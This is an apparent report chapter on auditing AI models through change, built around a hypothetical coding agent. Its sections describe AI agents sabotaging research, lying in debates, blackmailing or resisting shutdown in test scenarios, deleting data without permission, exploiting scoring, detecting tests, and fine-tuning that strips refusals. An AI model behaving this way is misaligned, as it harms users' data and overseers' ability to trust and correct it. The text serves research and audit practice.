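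All of this concerns untrained networks. Training creates specific patterns among the weights, and some higher-order effects that barely matter in a random network can become important. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which effects to track and updating that advice at every training step. An auditor would then need a record of the whole training run, because the final checkpoint alone might not show which effects to track. The inputs are also a difficulty, because Wu and colleagues used inputs with a known mathematical distribution, and no formula describes the tasks that customers give a coding agent.

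Results on trained networks are much more modest. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two types of methods on small language models. One extrapolates from the model's internal scores to outputs too rare to observe, without searching for inputs that produce them. The other, importance sampling, searches for such inputs and then corrects the estimate for having searched. For instance, an auditor might give the coding agent tasks with two failed restructurings 100 times as often as customers do, and count each resulting deletion as a hundredth of one. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

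In 2025, Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* made outperforming random sampling the organisation's main goal and reported progress on random networks and on trained two-layer networks. It also set out the conjecture behind the work, that an estimate from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling if the estimator knows how training selected the weights. The organisation's *AlgZoo* says that matching sampling on one trained model with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough, and the coding agent probably has billions of parameters.

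Unlike the interpretability teams, ARC has not scaled back its ambitions. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director plans to spend six months mainly on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, but again for random networks. If the method ever works on frontier models, it could reveal a hidden behaviour that no training input had brought out. At present, an auditor of the coding agent would do better to write tasks around suspected triggers.

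### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines an argument that does not analyse the weights. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent may be too capable for people to check its work directly, so the developer trains it through **debate**, in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answer and a judge decides which is right. The hope is that lying is a losing strategy, because an equally capable opponent can expose the lie.

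Their safety case rests on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest during use.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

The first claim needs a guarantee that the agent explored enough strategies during training. If the agent never answers some kind of question honestly, training cannot reward it for doing so, and a scheming model might avoid certain strategies on purpose. The second claim depends on the rules of the debate. A dishonest debater might make an argument so long and complicated that the opponent cannot find the error, even knowing there is one. Researchers have proposed rules to deal with this, but the sketch treats the problem as needing more work.

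Continued training supports the third claim. Good results in training show that the agent is honest on average on questions like those it has seen. Once it is in use, the questions change, partly because its own research opens up new ones, and it may answer some of them falsely. If the developer keeps running debates on the new questions and training the agent on the results, a false answer that an opponent exposes makes similar answers less likely. The agent can still make mistakes, but it should not be able to repeat the same kind for long. If the developer froze the weights, nothing would correct the agent when its work moved away from the training questions.

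This conflicts with ordinary auditing, where evaluators want a fixed model. The auditor of a debate-trained agent would have to examine the training process and check whether the debates cover enough of the agent's real work, whether the judge is still reliable, and whether corrections arrive quickly enough.

The fourth claim also makes the argument a poor fit for the coding agent. One false research result rarely causes a disaster, and a company can often repeat the experiment. But one wiped database can ruin a customer, and the data stays lost even if the agent learns from the mistake. The company would need backups or a confirmation step to make single errors tolerable before relying on this kind of argument.

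### What a new checkpoint would invalidate

Suppose the company had one result of each kind for checkpoint 40 and then trained the agent for another month. The new checkpoint would affect them quite differently:

| Result | What it covers | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a script the agent wrote | That script, within the world model | Still valid for the script, but new scripts need new proofs |
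| Proof about the confirmation program | That program's code | Still valid until someone changes the code or its surroundings |
| Compact proof about the network | The exact weights | No longer applies, though the same proof strategy may work again |
| Estimate of a rare output | The weights and a distribution of inputs | Needs recalculating, possibly with new advice |
| Debate-based argument | The agent and its continuing training | Survives only if the extra training preserved honesty and the debates continue |

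Gross and colleagues give some reason for optimism about compact proofs, because their strategies also worked on models that they had trained separately. The computer had to calculate a new guarantee for each model, but nobody had to invent a new proof. However, those models all learned the same simple task, whereas a month of reinforcement learning could give the coding agent a new way of deciding what to delete.

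Ammann notes that even if a proof remains valid, an outside party needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. A customer would therefore want the company to show that the confirmation program in the product matches the one in the proof.

The proof about the confirmation program is the most practical of these for the company because it holds however often the agent changes. But customers can approve more harmful deletions even when the program works as proved, so the company would still have to measure the confirmation step again with each new checkpoint.

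## What fine-tuning does to earlier safety findings

A bank that fine-tunes the coding agent on its own repositories probably wants a small change, such as code that follows its house style, but it doesn't know what else will change. Experiments since 2023 show that fine-tuning can affect behaviour that has little to do with the subject of the new training.

### Why training on one subject can affect another

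Different behaviours in a neural network share weights. The weights that help the agent handle ordinary code edits also affect whether it asks before deleting something.

In a very simple model, the agent adds two numbers and asks for permission if the total is above zero. Any coding task contributes −1, because the agent should not interrupt its user over every edit. A deletion contributes another +1.5, which brings the total to +0.5, so the agent asks. The bank then fine-tunes the agent on thousands of small edits in which it never asks, and this lowers the coding-task number to −1.6. A deletion now totals −0.1, so the agent goes ahead without asking, even though the bank's data contained no deletions.

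If the original safety training had raised the second number to +3, the agent would still ask. But safety training often seems to leave only a small margin. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the effect of safety training can be concentrated in the first few words of an answer, and that a few directions in a network's internal activity account for much of its refusal behaviour. Ordinary tests can miss how small the margin is, as they did with the deliberately fragile models that Jiang and colleagues built.

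### Safety can fall during ordinary training

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning a model on a few examples designed for the purpose could undo its safety training. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened it, but less. This was a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because existing safeguards mostly dealt with what people typed into a finished model.

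The models in that study are long out of date, but developers' own training can still have a similar effect. Latif and colleagues tested twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. One branch, Instruct, answers directly. The other, Think, writes out its reasoning first. The researchers gave each checkpoint harmful requests from two standard test sets and had an AI judge count the final answers that gave real help:

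| OLMo 3 checkpoint | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Final Instruct | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Final Think | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning made both branches much safer than the base model. The next stage, which trained the models to prefer the better of two answers, made both less safe. Reinforcement learning then recovered some of the lost safety on SORRY-Bench.

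For Instruct, the rise on SORRY-Bench between supervised fine-tuning and the final checkpoint was about four answers out of 436, which could easily be chance. The rise on AILuminate was about 60 out of 1,200. An auditor who had tested only the earlier checkpoint would have reported half the final rate on AILuminate.

The two branches are harder to compare with each other. Think was less safe than Instruct at each matching stage, but the developers trained them on different data and with different objectives, so the study cannot isolate the effect of training a model to reason. The researchers also let the Think models write up to 12,000 tokens and the Instruct models only 1,024.

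Five other OLMo 3 models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3%, for the model trained to follow instructions, to 55.7%, for the model trained on general tasks. The latter rate was higher than the base model's. The choice of tasks and rewards appears to matter a great deal, although here too the models differed in several ways.

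Latif and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, because users can turn their written reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest increase, in the 8-billion-parameter model, may have been due to chance. When the judge also counted harmful content in the reasoning, the increases were 5.2 to 13.4 points. A customer who switches the coding agent to a reasoning mode therefore has a reason to repeat the safety tests, even without further training.

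Developers may be able to recover some of the lost safety. The researchers tried this on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-3B, rather than on OLMo 3. VibeThinker gave harmful help in 15.4% of its responses, counting both reasoning and answers, compared with 10.5% for the model it came from. To lower that rate, the researchers repeatedly made 30 slightly altered copies of VibeThinker, scored them on a few harmful and harmless requests, and moved the weights towards the copies that scored best. They also pulled the weights back towards their starting values to protect the model's other abilities.

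This reduced the unsafe rate to 9.9%, and the model solved 185 of 200 mathematics problems instead of 186. Without the pull back, the rate fell only to 13.8%, and that drop may have been due to chance. The result is promising but needs repeating, because the same AI model judged both the training and the test, the researchers had already tried earlier versions on the same 200 test requests, and they reported only one training run. A better refusal rate also doesn't show that the training restored other behaviors, such as asking before deletions.

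### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding examples in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term **emergent misalignment** for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

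*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, training on secure code and training on insecure code presented as educational material. Neither produced the effect. The second control suggests that flawed code does not cause the effect when the user has asked for it. The models seem to have learned from the assistant letting its users down.

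Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and by reinforcement learning in which the model exploited its scoring. The reinforcement learning result is the most relevant to the coding agent, because a loophole in the scoring might teach it to cheat on software tests, which might also make it less careful with customers' data.

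One explanation is that fine-tuning switches on a general "evil persona" the model already contains. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Soligo and colleagues found a single direction in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that seemed to control the effect. Adding it to the normal model produced misaligned answers up to 50% of the time, and taking it out of the misaligned model removed the misalignment. If every misaligned model used the same direction, auditors could simply look for it.

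Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect depends much more on the training data. Before fine-tuning, they used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the harmful training examples. After fine-tuning, an AI judge scored each answer for evilness. Prompts closer to the training data produced worse answers. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with only −0.07 for the models before the harmful training. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such pattern, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning just switches on a persona.

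The correlation of −0.73 makes the prediction look better than it would be for an individual prompt. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something evil. The insecure code dataset did not have this problem.

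They also rewrote some of the training data without changing its content, turning requests for advice into requests for code and the reverse. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The internal directions varied too. Those from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were quite similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned. An auditor who searched the coding agent for a direction found in another model could therefore miss the problem, or make it worse by removing that direction.

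The bank could still use the distance measure to decide what to test first. Before fine-tuning, it could rank the original audit's tasks by how close they are to its own data, then rerun the closest ones afterwards. But the ranking wouldn't give the bank a failure rate. It also isn't clear how well it would work for ordinary banking software, because Li, Dai and colleagues studied deliberately harmful datasets.

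### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Reading every training example and removing anything suspicious may not be enough to protect the bank. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

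Cloud and colleagues called this **subliminal learning**. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it for only four animals. This effect matters for audits because developers often use one model to write training data for another. If the coding company used an older, careless checkpoint to write examples of routine bug fixes, the new agent might pick up the carelessness even though the examples contain no deletions. OpenAI has proposed that developers be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, which would at least help an auditor work out where to look.

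Nief and colleagues found the effect to be quite fragile in open models. Their explanation centres on **LoRA**, a cheap and common method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

W₀ is a table of original weights, B and A are two much thinner tables, and α scales the correction. The **rank**, r, limits how many independent directions the correction can use. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Training a rank-8 correction means learning only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

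The transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, weak at very low or very high ranks, and absent when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. No single rank was safe, because the rank at which transfer peaked depended on the preference. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, while a preference for eagles transferred best at rank 64 and would have been easy to miss in the original experiment.

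The system prompt mattered at least as much. In one experiment, a Qwen student model was trained with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named the wolf, the teacher's favourite animal, in 97.9% of answers. When the test prompt correctly identified it as Qwen, it did so in 0.9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on a trait. This should reassure developers worried about accidental transfer, but the sensitivity to prompts makes auditing harder. A trait that appears under one system prompt and vanishes under another is a hidden behaviour triggered by the prompt. The bank should therefore test the fine-tuned agent with both the exact system prompt used in its training and the one the bank's staff will use.

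It is also too early to conclude that LoRA causes the effect in every model. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the transfer in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 has the same cause. However, the new experiments tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, and do not show that a habit as complicated as carelessness with databases would transfer in the same way.

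### When good behaviour carries over

Alignment training can also have effects far from its subject. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied tests in which a Claude model works as an agent in a fictional organisation and has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers fine-tuned copies of it on different data and repeated the tests:

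| Additional training | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more discussion of the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Conversations that advise users on their own dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the larger set of dilemmas, using about one twenty-eighth as much data, even though the conversations involved no tools and no choice by the AI about its own conduct. The copy trained on them also did best overall on a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

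Anthropic saw the same problem in a released model. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the test-like scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether good behaviour survives later training. They trained a small model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and then applied reinforcement learning. The benefits lasted, and the model continued to improve. But this reinforcement learning was also meant to make the model harmless, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the benefits would survive a month of training that rewards only finished coding tasks, or a customer's fine-tuning. The researchers do not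 claim their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its scoring when training encourages it to.

In December 2026, Lindsey gave a less hopeful account of Anthropic's experience, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. The drop from 22% to 15% shows poor generalisation even to very similar situations, and the advice conversations are an exception that took a lot of experimentation to find. Developers therefore have to test whether their training generalises broadly.

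What a model learned earlier also affects what it learns from new data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before the usual alignment training. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes two models that then learned the same cheese preferences. One had been trained on documents that explained these preferences by pro-American values, and it became more pro-American on policy questions. The other had been trained on documents about affordability, and it came to prefer accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

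The same method reduced misconduct by Qwen3-32B in shutdown scenarios from 54% to 7%, though the researchers did not test whether this reduction would last through reinforcement learning. The cheese experiment gives the coding company reason to be careful about reusing evidence from one checkpoint for another. Even if the bank's data did no harm to checkpoint 40, it could affect checkpoint 45 differently because the two checkpoints had different training.

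### Testing for changes that other people will make

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over later training, but it can try the worst changes itself before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a nearly finished checkpoint to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They wanted to know whether it could reach the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

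The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good tools for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could collect specialised data but could not train a model of similar quality from scratch. To simulate the attacker, they used OpenAI's best training methods.

Further training reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving the model's abilities. A safety case that relied on its tendency to refuse would therefore have failed.

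Fine-tuning did less to weaken the argument from inability. The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. But it beat o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, on only one of the internal biology tests, by one point. The two models scored about the same on average in tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. The extra training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity results, and every version scored 0% on simulated network attacks unless it received hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area.

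Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try further pretraining on the material that OpenAI had filtered out. Many of the model's failures in cybersecurity also came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Better software around the model might fix some of these without changing its weights.

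Passing a test like this shows that the model resisted the testers' attempts within their budget. The gpt-oss testers made serious attempts with unusually good methods, so their result is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate for the unmodified model. But it doesn't establish a limit on what anyone could do with the weights, and it becomes weaker as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Covering every possible update within some range would require a mathematical bound.

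The coding company could run a milder version of this test for honest customers. It could collect 20 datasets like those its customers use, fine-tune a copy of the agent on each, and give every copy 3,000 test tasks. Suppose no copy takes an unauthorised destructive action. The 60,000 clean tasks would still come from only 20 independent examples of fine-tuning. If the datasets are a random sample, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of customers' datasets would produce a copy that fails the same test, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05.

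This calculation does not apply to a customer who wants to make the agent destructive, because that customer will not choose a dataset at random. To test for this, the company needs people who deliberately try to cause the failure. If it provides fine-tuning as a service, it can also inspect the customer's data and check the new weights for signs of harmful training, but it can do neither when the customer fine-tunes published weights independently.

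### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Because attackers can easily remove refusals, researchers are looking for safeguards that withstand further training. One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its pretraining data. Another, tamper-resistant training, adjusts the weights so that later harmful fine-tuning has less effect. Wallace and colleagues expect developers to need such methods as small open models become more capable.

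The researchers' own evidence on filtering is discouraging but limited. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. The researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, did the same to o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and no such reduction, and compared the two. Gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general abilities would suggest, so the reduction apparently made little difference. But half the data is still a lot to learn from, and removing a subject completely could have a larger effect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) does report that filtering pretraining data can produce tamper-resistant safeguards.

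A useful test of such a safeguard would measure how much training it takes to break it, and compare that with the amount needed for an unprotected copy of the same model. Suppose the coding company tries to make the agent's habit of asking permission more durable. In the first attack, the unprotected agent loses the habit after 100 training steps and the protected one after 2,000. The testers then change the data and the training settings, and the protected agent loses the habit after 150 steps. The company should report 150, because an attacker can choose the method that works best.

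The testers also need to check that honest customers can still fine-tune the protected agent. A safeguard that resists all further training would preserve the agent's safe behavior, but it would also stop the bank from training the agent to follow its house style.

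## Deciding when a change requires a new audit

A company that updates its product every week can't repeat a month-long audit each time. It needs a way to decide which changes require a new audit, preferably one agreed on before an approaching launch pressures people to classify a change as minor.

### From a change to a decision

A good safety case already links each piece of evidence to a part of the claim, so the company can assess a change in four steps:

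1. Record every difference from the last fully audited version, including the weights, system prompt, tools, permissions, safeguards, serving settings and types of customer.
2. Go through the sub-claims in the safety case and ask whether the evidence for each would still be true of the new version.
3. Choose how much to test. The company can skip testing if the change affects nothing that the agent reads or does, such as a correction to the billing page. A partial test is enough if the company can identify the tasks that the change might affect. If the weights have changed, or nobody can tell how far the effects reach, the company should repeat the full audit.
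4. Write down the decision, the assumption behind it and the result that would show it was wrong. Someone with no stake in the release should sign it.

Each new version has to be compared with the last fully audited version, not the previous release, because ten changes that each look minor could have a large combined effect.

The company can make some of these decisions in advance by setting **re-audit conditions**, which are events or thresholds that require it to repeat all or part of the audit. For the coding agent, these might include any change to the weights, any new tool that can delete or overwrite data, an unauthorised deletion in real use, and a rise in database tasks to more than 10% of all tasks. The three-month limit in the company's claim is also a re-audit condition.

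### Three changes to the coding agent

Suppose the company adds an instruction to the agent's system prompt to keep messages under 50 words. This could affect safety, even though it looks harmless. The line about brevity that made Anthropic's coding agent worse also looked harmless. Under the company's claim, a user's confirmation counts as permission only if the user has seen what would be lost, and a 50-word warning may leave out half of it.

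A partial test is reasonable. Suppose 1 in 20 customers' tasks gives the agent a chance to delete something, the original 5,000 test tasks had the same proportion, and the one failure was among those 250. If the company runs 1,000 new deletion tasks with the new prompt and sees no failures, it can combine that result with the 4,750 original tasks that involved no deletion and claim with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below about 0.92 in 1,000. This saves thousands of tasks, but it assumes that the new line does not affect the agent's behaviour on other tasks. The company should record that assumption and check it on a sample of those tasks.

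Next, suppose the company gives the agent a tool for managing cloud backups. The program that enforces confirmations covers the ordinary delete command but not the new tool, so a proof about that program no longer shows that all of the customer's data is protected. The old test tasks contained no backups, and graders who looked only at the repository would not notice a missing backup. The company should extend the confirmation program to the tool, have the graders check the backups, and run a full set of tasks that use the tool. The old results still apply to customers who leave the tool switched off.

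A tool that only reads web pages would need less testing because it cannot delete anything. It would still need some, because a web page can contain malicious instructions that cause the agent to delete something with another tool.

The third change, the bank's fine-tune, alters the weights, so the bank's copy needs a full audit even if the training data contained only routine edits. The bank can still reuse the graders, the confirmation program and many of the test tasks. The bank knows its own work best and the company knows the tests, so their contract should specify which of them runs the audit.

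### What the law requires

Four sets of rules deal with modified models. The European Union changed some of its dates in July 2026, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains:

| Rules | Change that creates new duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The developer has reason to think its case for acceptable risk no longer holds | Voluntary, but fines for breaking the underlying law have been possible since 2 August 2026 |
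| EU guidelines on modifying general-purpose models | Another company modifies the model using more than a third of the original training computation | Published in July 2025; not legally binding |
| EU rules on high-risk systems | A substantial modification, or a new high-risk purpose | Apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of products |
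| California's SB 53 | Release of a substantially modified frontier model | In force since January 2026 |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the most detailed of these on re-auditing. Under it, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report before release. The report has to explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. Those conditions work much like the coding company's re-audit conditions.

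The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computation per answer, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It can reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate, so the code allows partial audits.

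A developer must send the AI Office an updated report within five business days. If it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report, it can delay the full version by up to 15 business days. A developer can skip the six-monthly update for the most capable models if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and resources have not changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

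To use this last exception, the developer compares the new model with a reference model that has completed the full risk assessment or was on the market before the code. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Nothing else, including known differences between the models, may suggest a material increase in risk. A model that qualifies may also skip independent outside evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

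This saves effort on near-identical versions, but the benchmarks mainly limit how capable the new version can be. A new checkpoint could match the old one's scores and still be much more likely to delete files without asking. The condition about known differences covers such tendencies only if the developer has looked for them. The code also seems to allow a chain of comparisons, since a model that skipped outside evaluation could become the reference for the next one if it completed the developer's own full assessment.

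Many companies will never have to apply the code. The experts who led its drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk obligations, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code also concentrates on weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation, so it would rarely cover the loss of one customer's database.

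### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, describes how the company meets both the European code and SB 53. OpenAI will update a Model Report if, for example, further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities, a new use materially increases risk, or a serious incident occurs. It will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

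Some of OpenAI's wording is looser than the code's. OpenAI considers the six-monthly update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", whereas the code waives it only if neither the model's capabilities nor its tendencies have changed at all. A model that became less honest without becoming more capable could qualify for OpenAI's exception, although OpenAI's general rule might still require an update. The code also commits developers to lighter tests at set trigger points, while OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run them, for instance when it releases an updated model.

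The framework describes how OpenAI meets baseline legal requirements, and the company's other policies go further in places. It is the clearest public account of how OpenAI interprets those requirements, but it leaves the company a lot of discretion.

SB 53 leaves even more of this decision to developers. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI's framework applies its update rule to models subject to the EU's AI Act and sets no separate test for California.

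### When someone else modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes another firm's general-purpose model can become the legal provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

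Suppose training the coding agent took 3 × 10^25 operations. The bank would reach the threshold at 10^25, but its fine-tune might take only 10^20, 100,000 times less. Qi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen examples can undo a model's safety training, so staying below the threshold is no evidence that a fine-tuned model is still safe.

The European Commission set the threshold to avoid burdening every small company that adapts a model, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. A company whose modification does reach it has to document only its own changes and new training data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

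Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the threshold applies only to companies other than the original developer. A model legally remains the same model no matter how much more its original developer trains it, so the developer's duty to reassess it comes from other rules, such as those on Model Reports.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. These systems need a new assessment after a **substantial modification**, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If another organisation makes the modification, it takes over the provider's duties, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. An organisation also takes on these duties if it uses a general-purpose tool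 for a high-risk purpose. The bank could therefore acquire them by using the coding agent to sift job applications, even if it did not change the model's weights.

High-risk systems already in service when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but gives them a reason to delay updates that would make a system safer.

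### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI seek approval for future changes together with the product. The maker submits a **predetermined change control plan**, which has three parts:

- a description of the changes it intends to make;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results that a new version must achieve;
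- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the protocol controls those risks.

For example, the maker of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each version to detect at least 90% of the strokes in a test set that the developers have never used for training. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release versions that meet it without a new submission. Other significant changes, such as using the software to look for tumours, still need a separate review.

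The coding company could make a similar agreement with its auditor. For three months, it might be allowed to reword parts of the system prompt that don't concern permissions and to retrain the agent on new bug fixes, as long as each version passes a fresh set of tasks. This would suit a company that updates its model as often as Cursor does. But the test would have to be stricter than the original requirement of 3,000 clean tasks, because each new version gives an unsafe agent another chance to pass by luck.

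The side effects of planned changes would be much harder to predict for a general model than for a stroke detector. The detector has one purpose, and experts can label the correct answer for each scan. Training a general model to write insecure code, one of its many uses, can change how it answers questions about other subjects. A plan that specifies the training data exactly may therefore still not limit the effects. A general model may also detect the agreed tests and behave differently in them.

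No regulator currently approves such plans for general-purpose models. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment.

### When the provider changes the model

A customer that uses a model through another company's service may not know when the model has changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) studied how long a fairness audit of such a model stays accurate. Models from five developers acted as venture capital investors, deciding whether to fund a start-up and how much to give it. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Each run tested 216 founder profiles, 25 times each. Facchini made 248,400 calls to the models in total, in September 2025, September 2026 and October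 2026.

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier a year later. Its pattern of bias had changed, even though the prompts were identical. A difference this large would arise by chance about 5 times in 1,000. The preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names over White American ones disappeared. Five weeks later the elite preference was 0.38, so it was fairly stable over short periods.

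None of the nine effects Facchini measured changed significantly on its own under the strictest test, and the 2025 records don't show which model produced the answers. The study is therefore good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence about which biases changed and why.

The newer models kept the preference for elite universities, which appeared in all 16 runs on the main pitch. In October, Facchini tested six models on six pitches and found a statistically clear preference in 33 of the 36 combinations. But the overall pattern of bias differed between the old and new models in all four pairs. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often and, among the founders it funded, gave elite ones €30,435 more. With the new model, the gap in amounts fell to €9,403, but the gap in funding rates rose to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts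 would have reported an improvement. Three of the four comparisons were a year apart, so the change of model may not explain all of the difference.

Facchini distinguishes two ways a service can change while a customer is using it. In **version drift**, the provider changes how it serves the same model. For example, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In **product drift**, the provider replaces or removes the model. For example, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026. Facchini could not tell from the outputs alone which kind of drift had affected GPT-4.1.

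Facchini also examined the documentation and contracts of the five developers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. DeepSeek aside, these were the periods of notice for retiring a generally available model:

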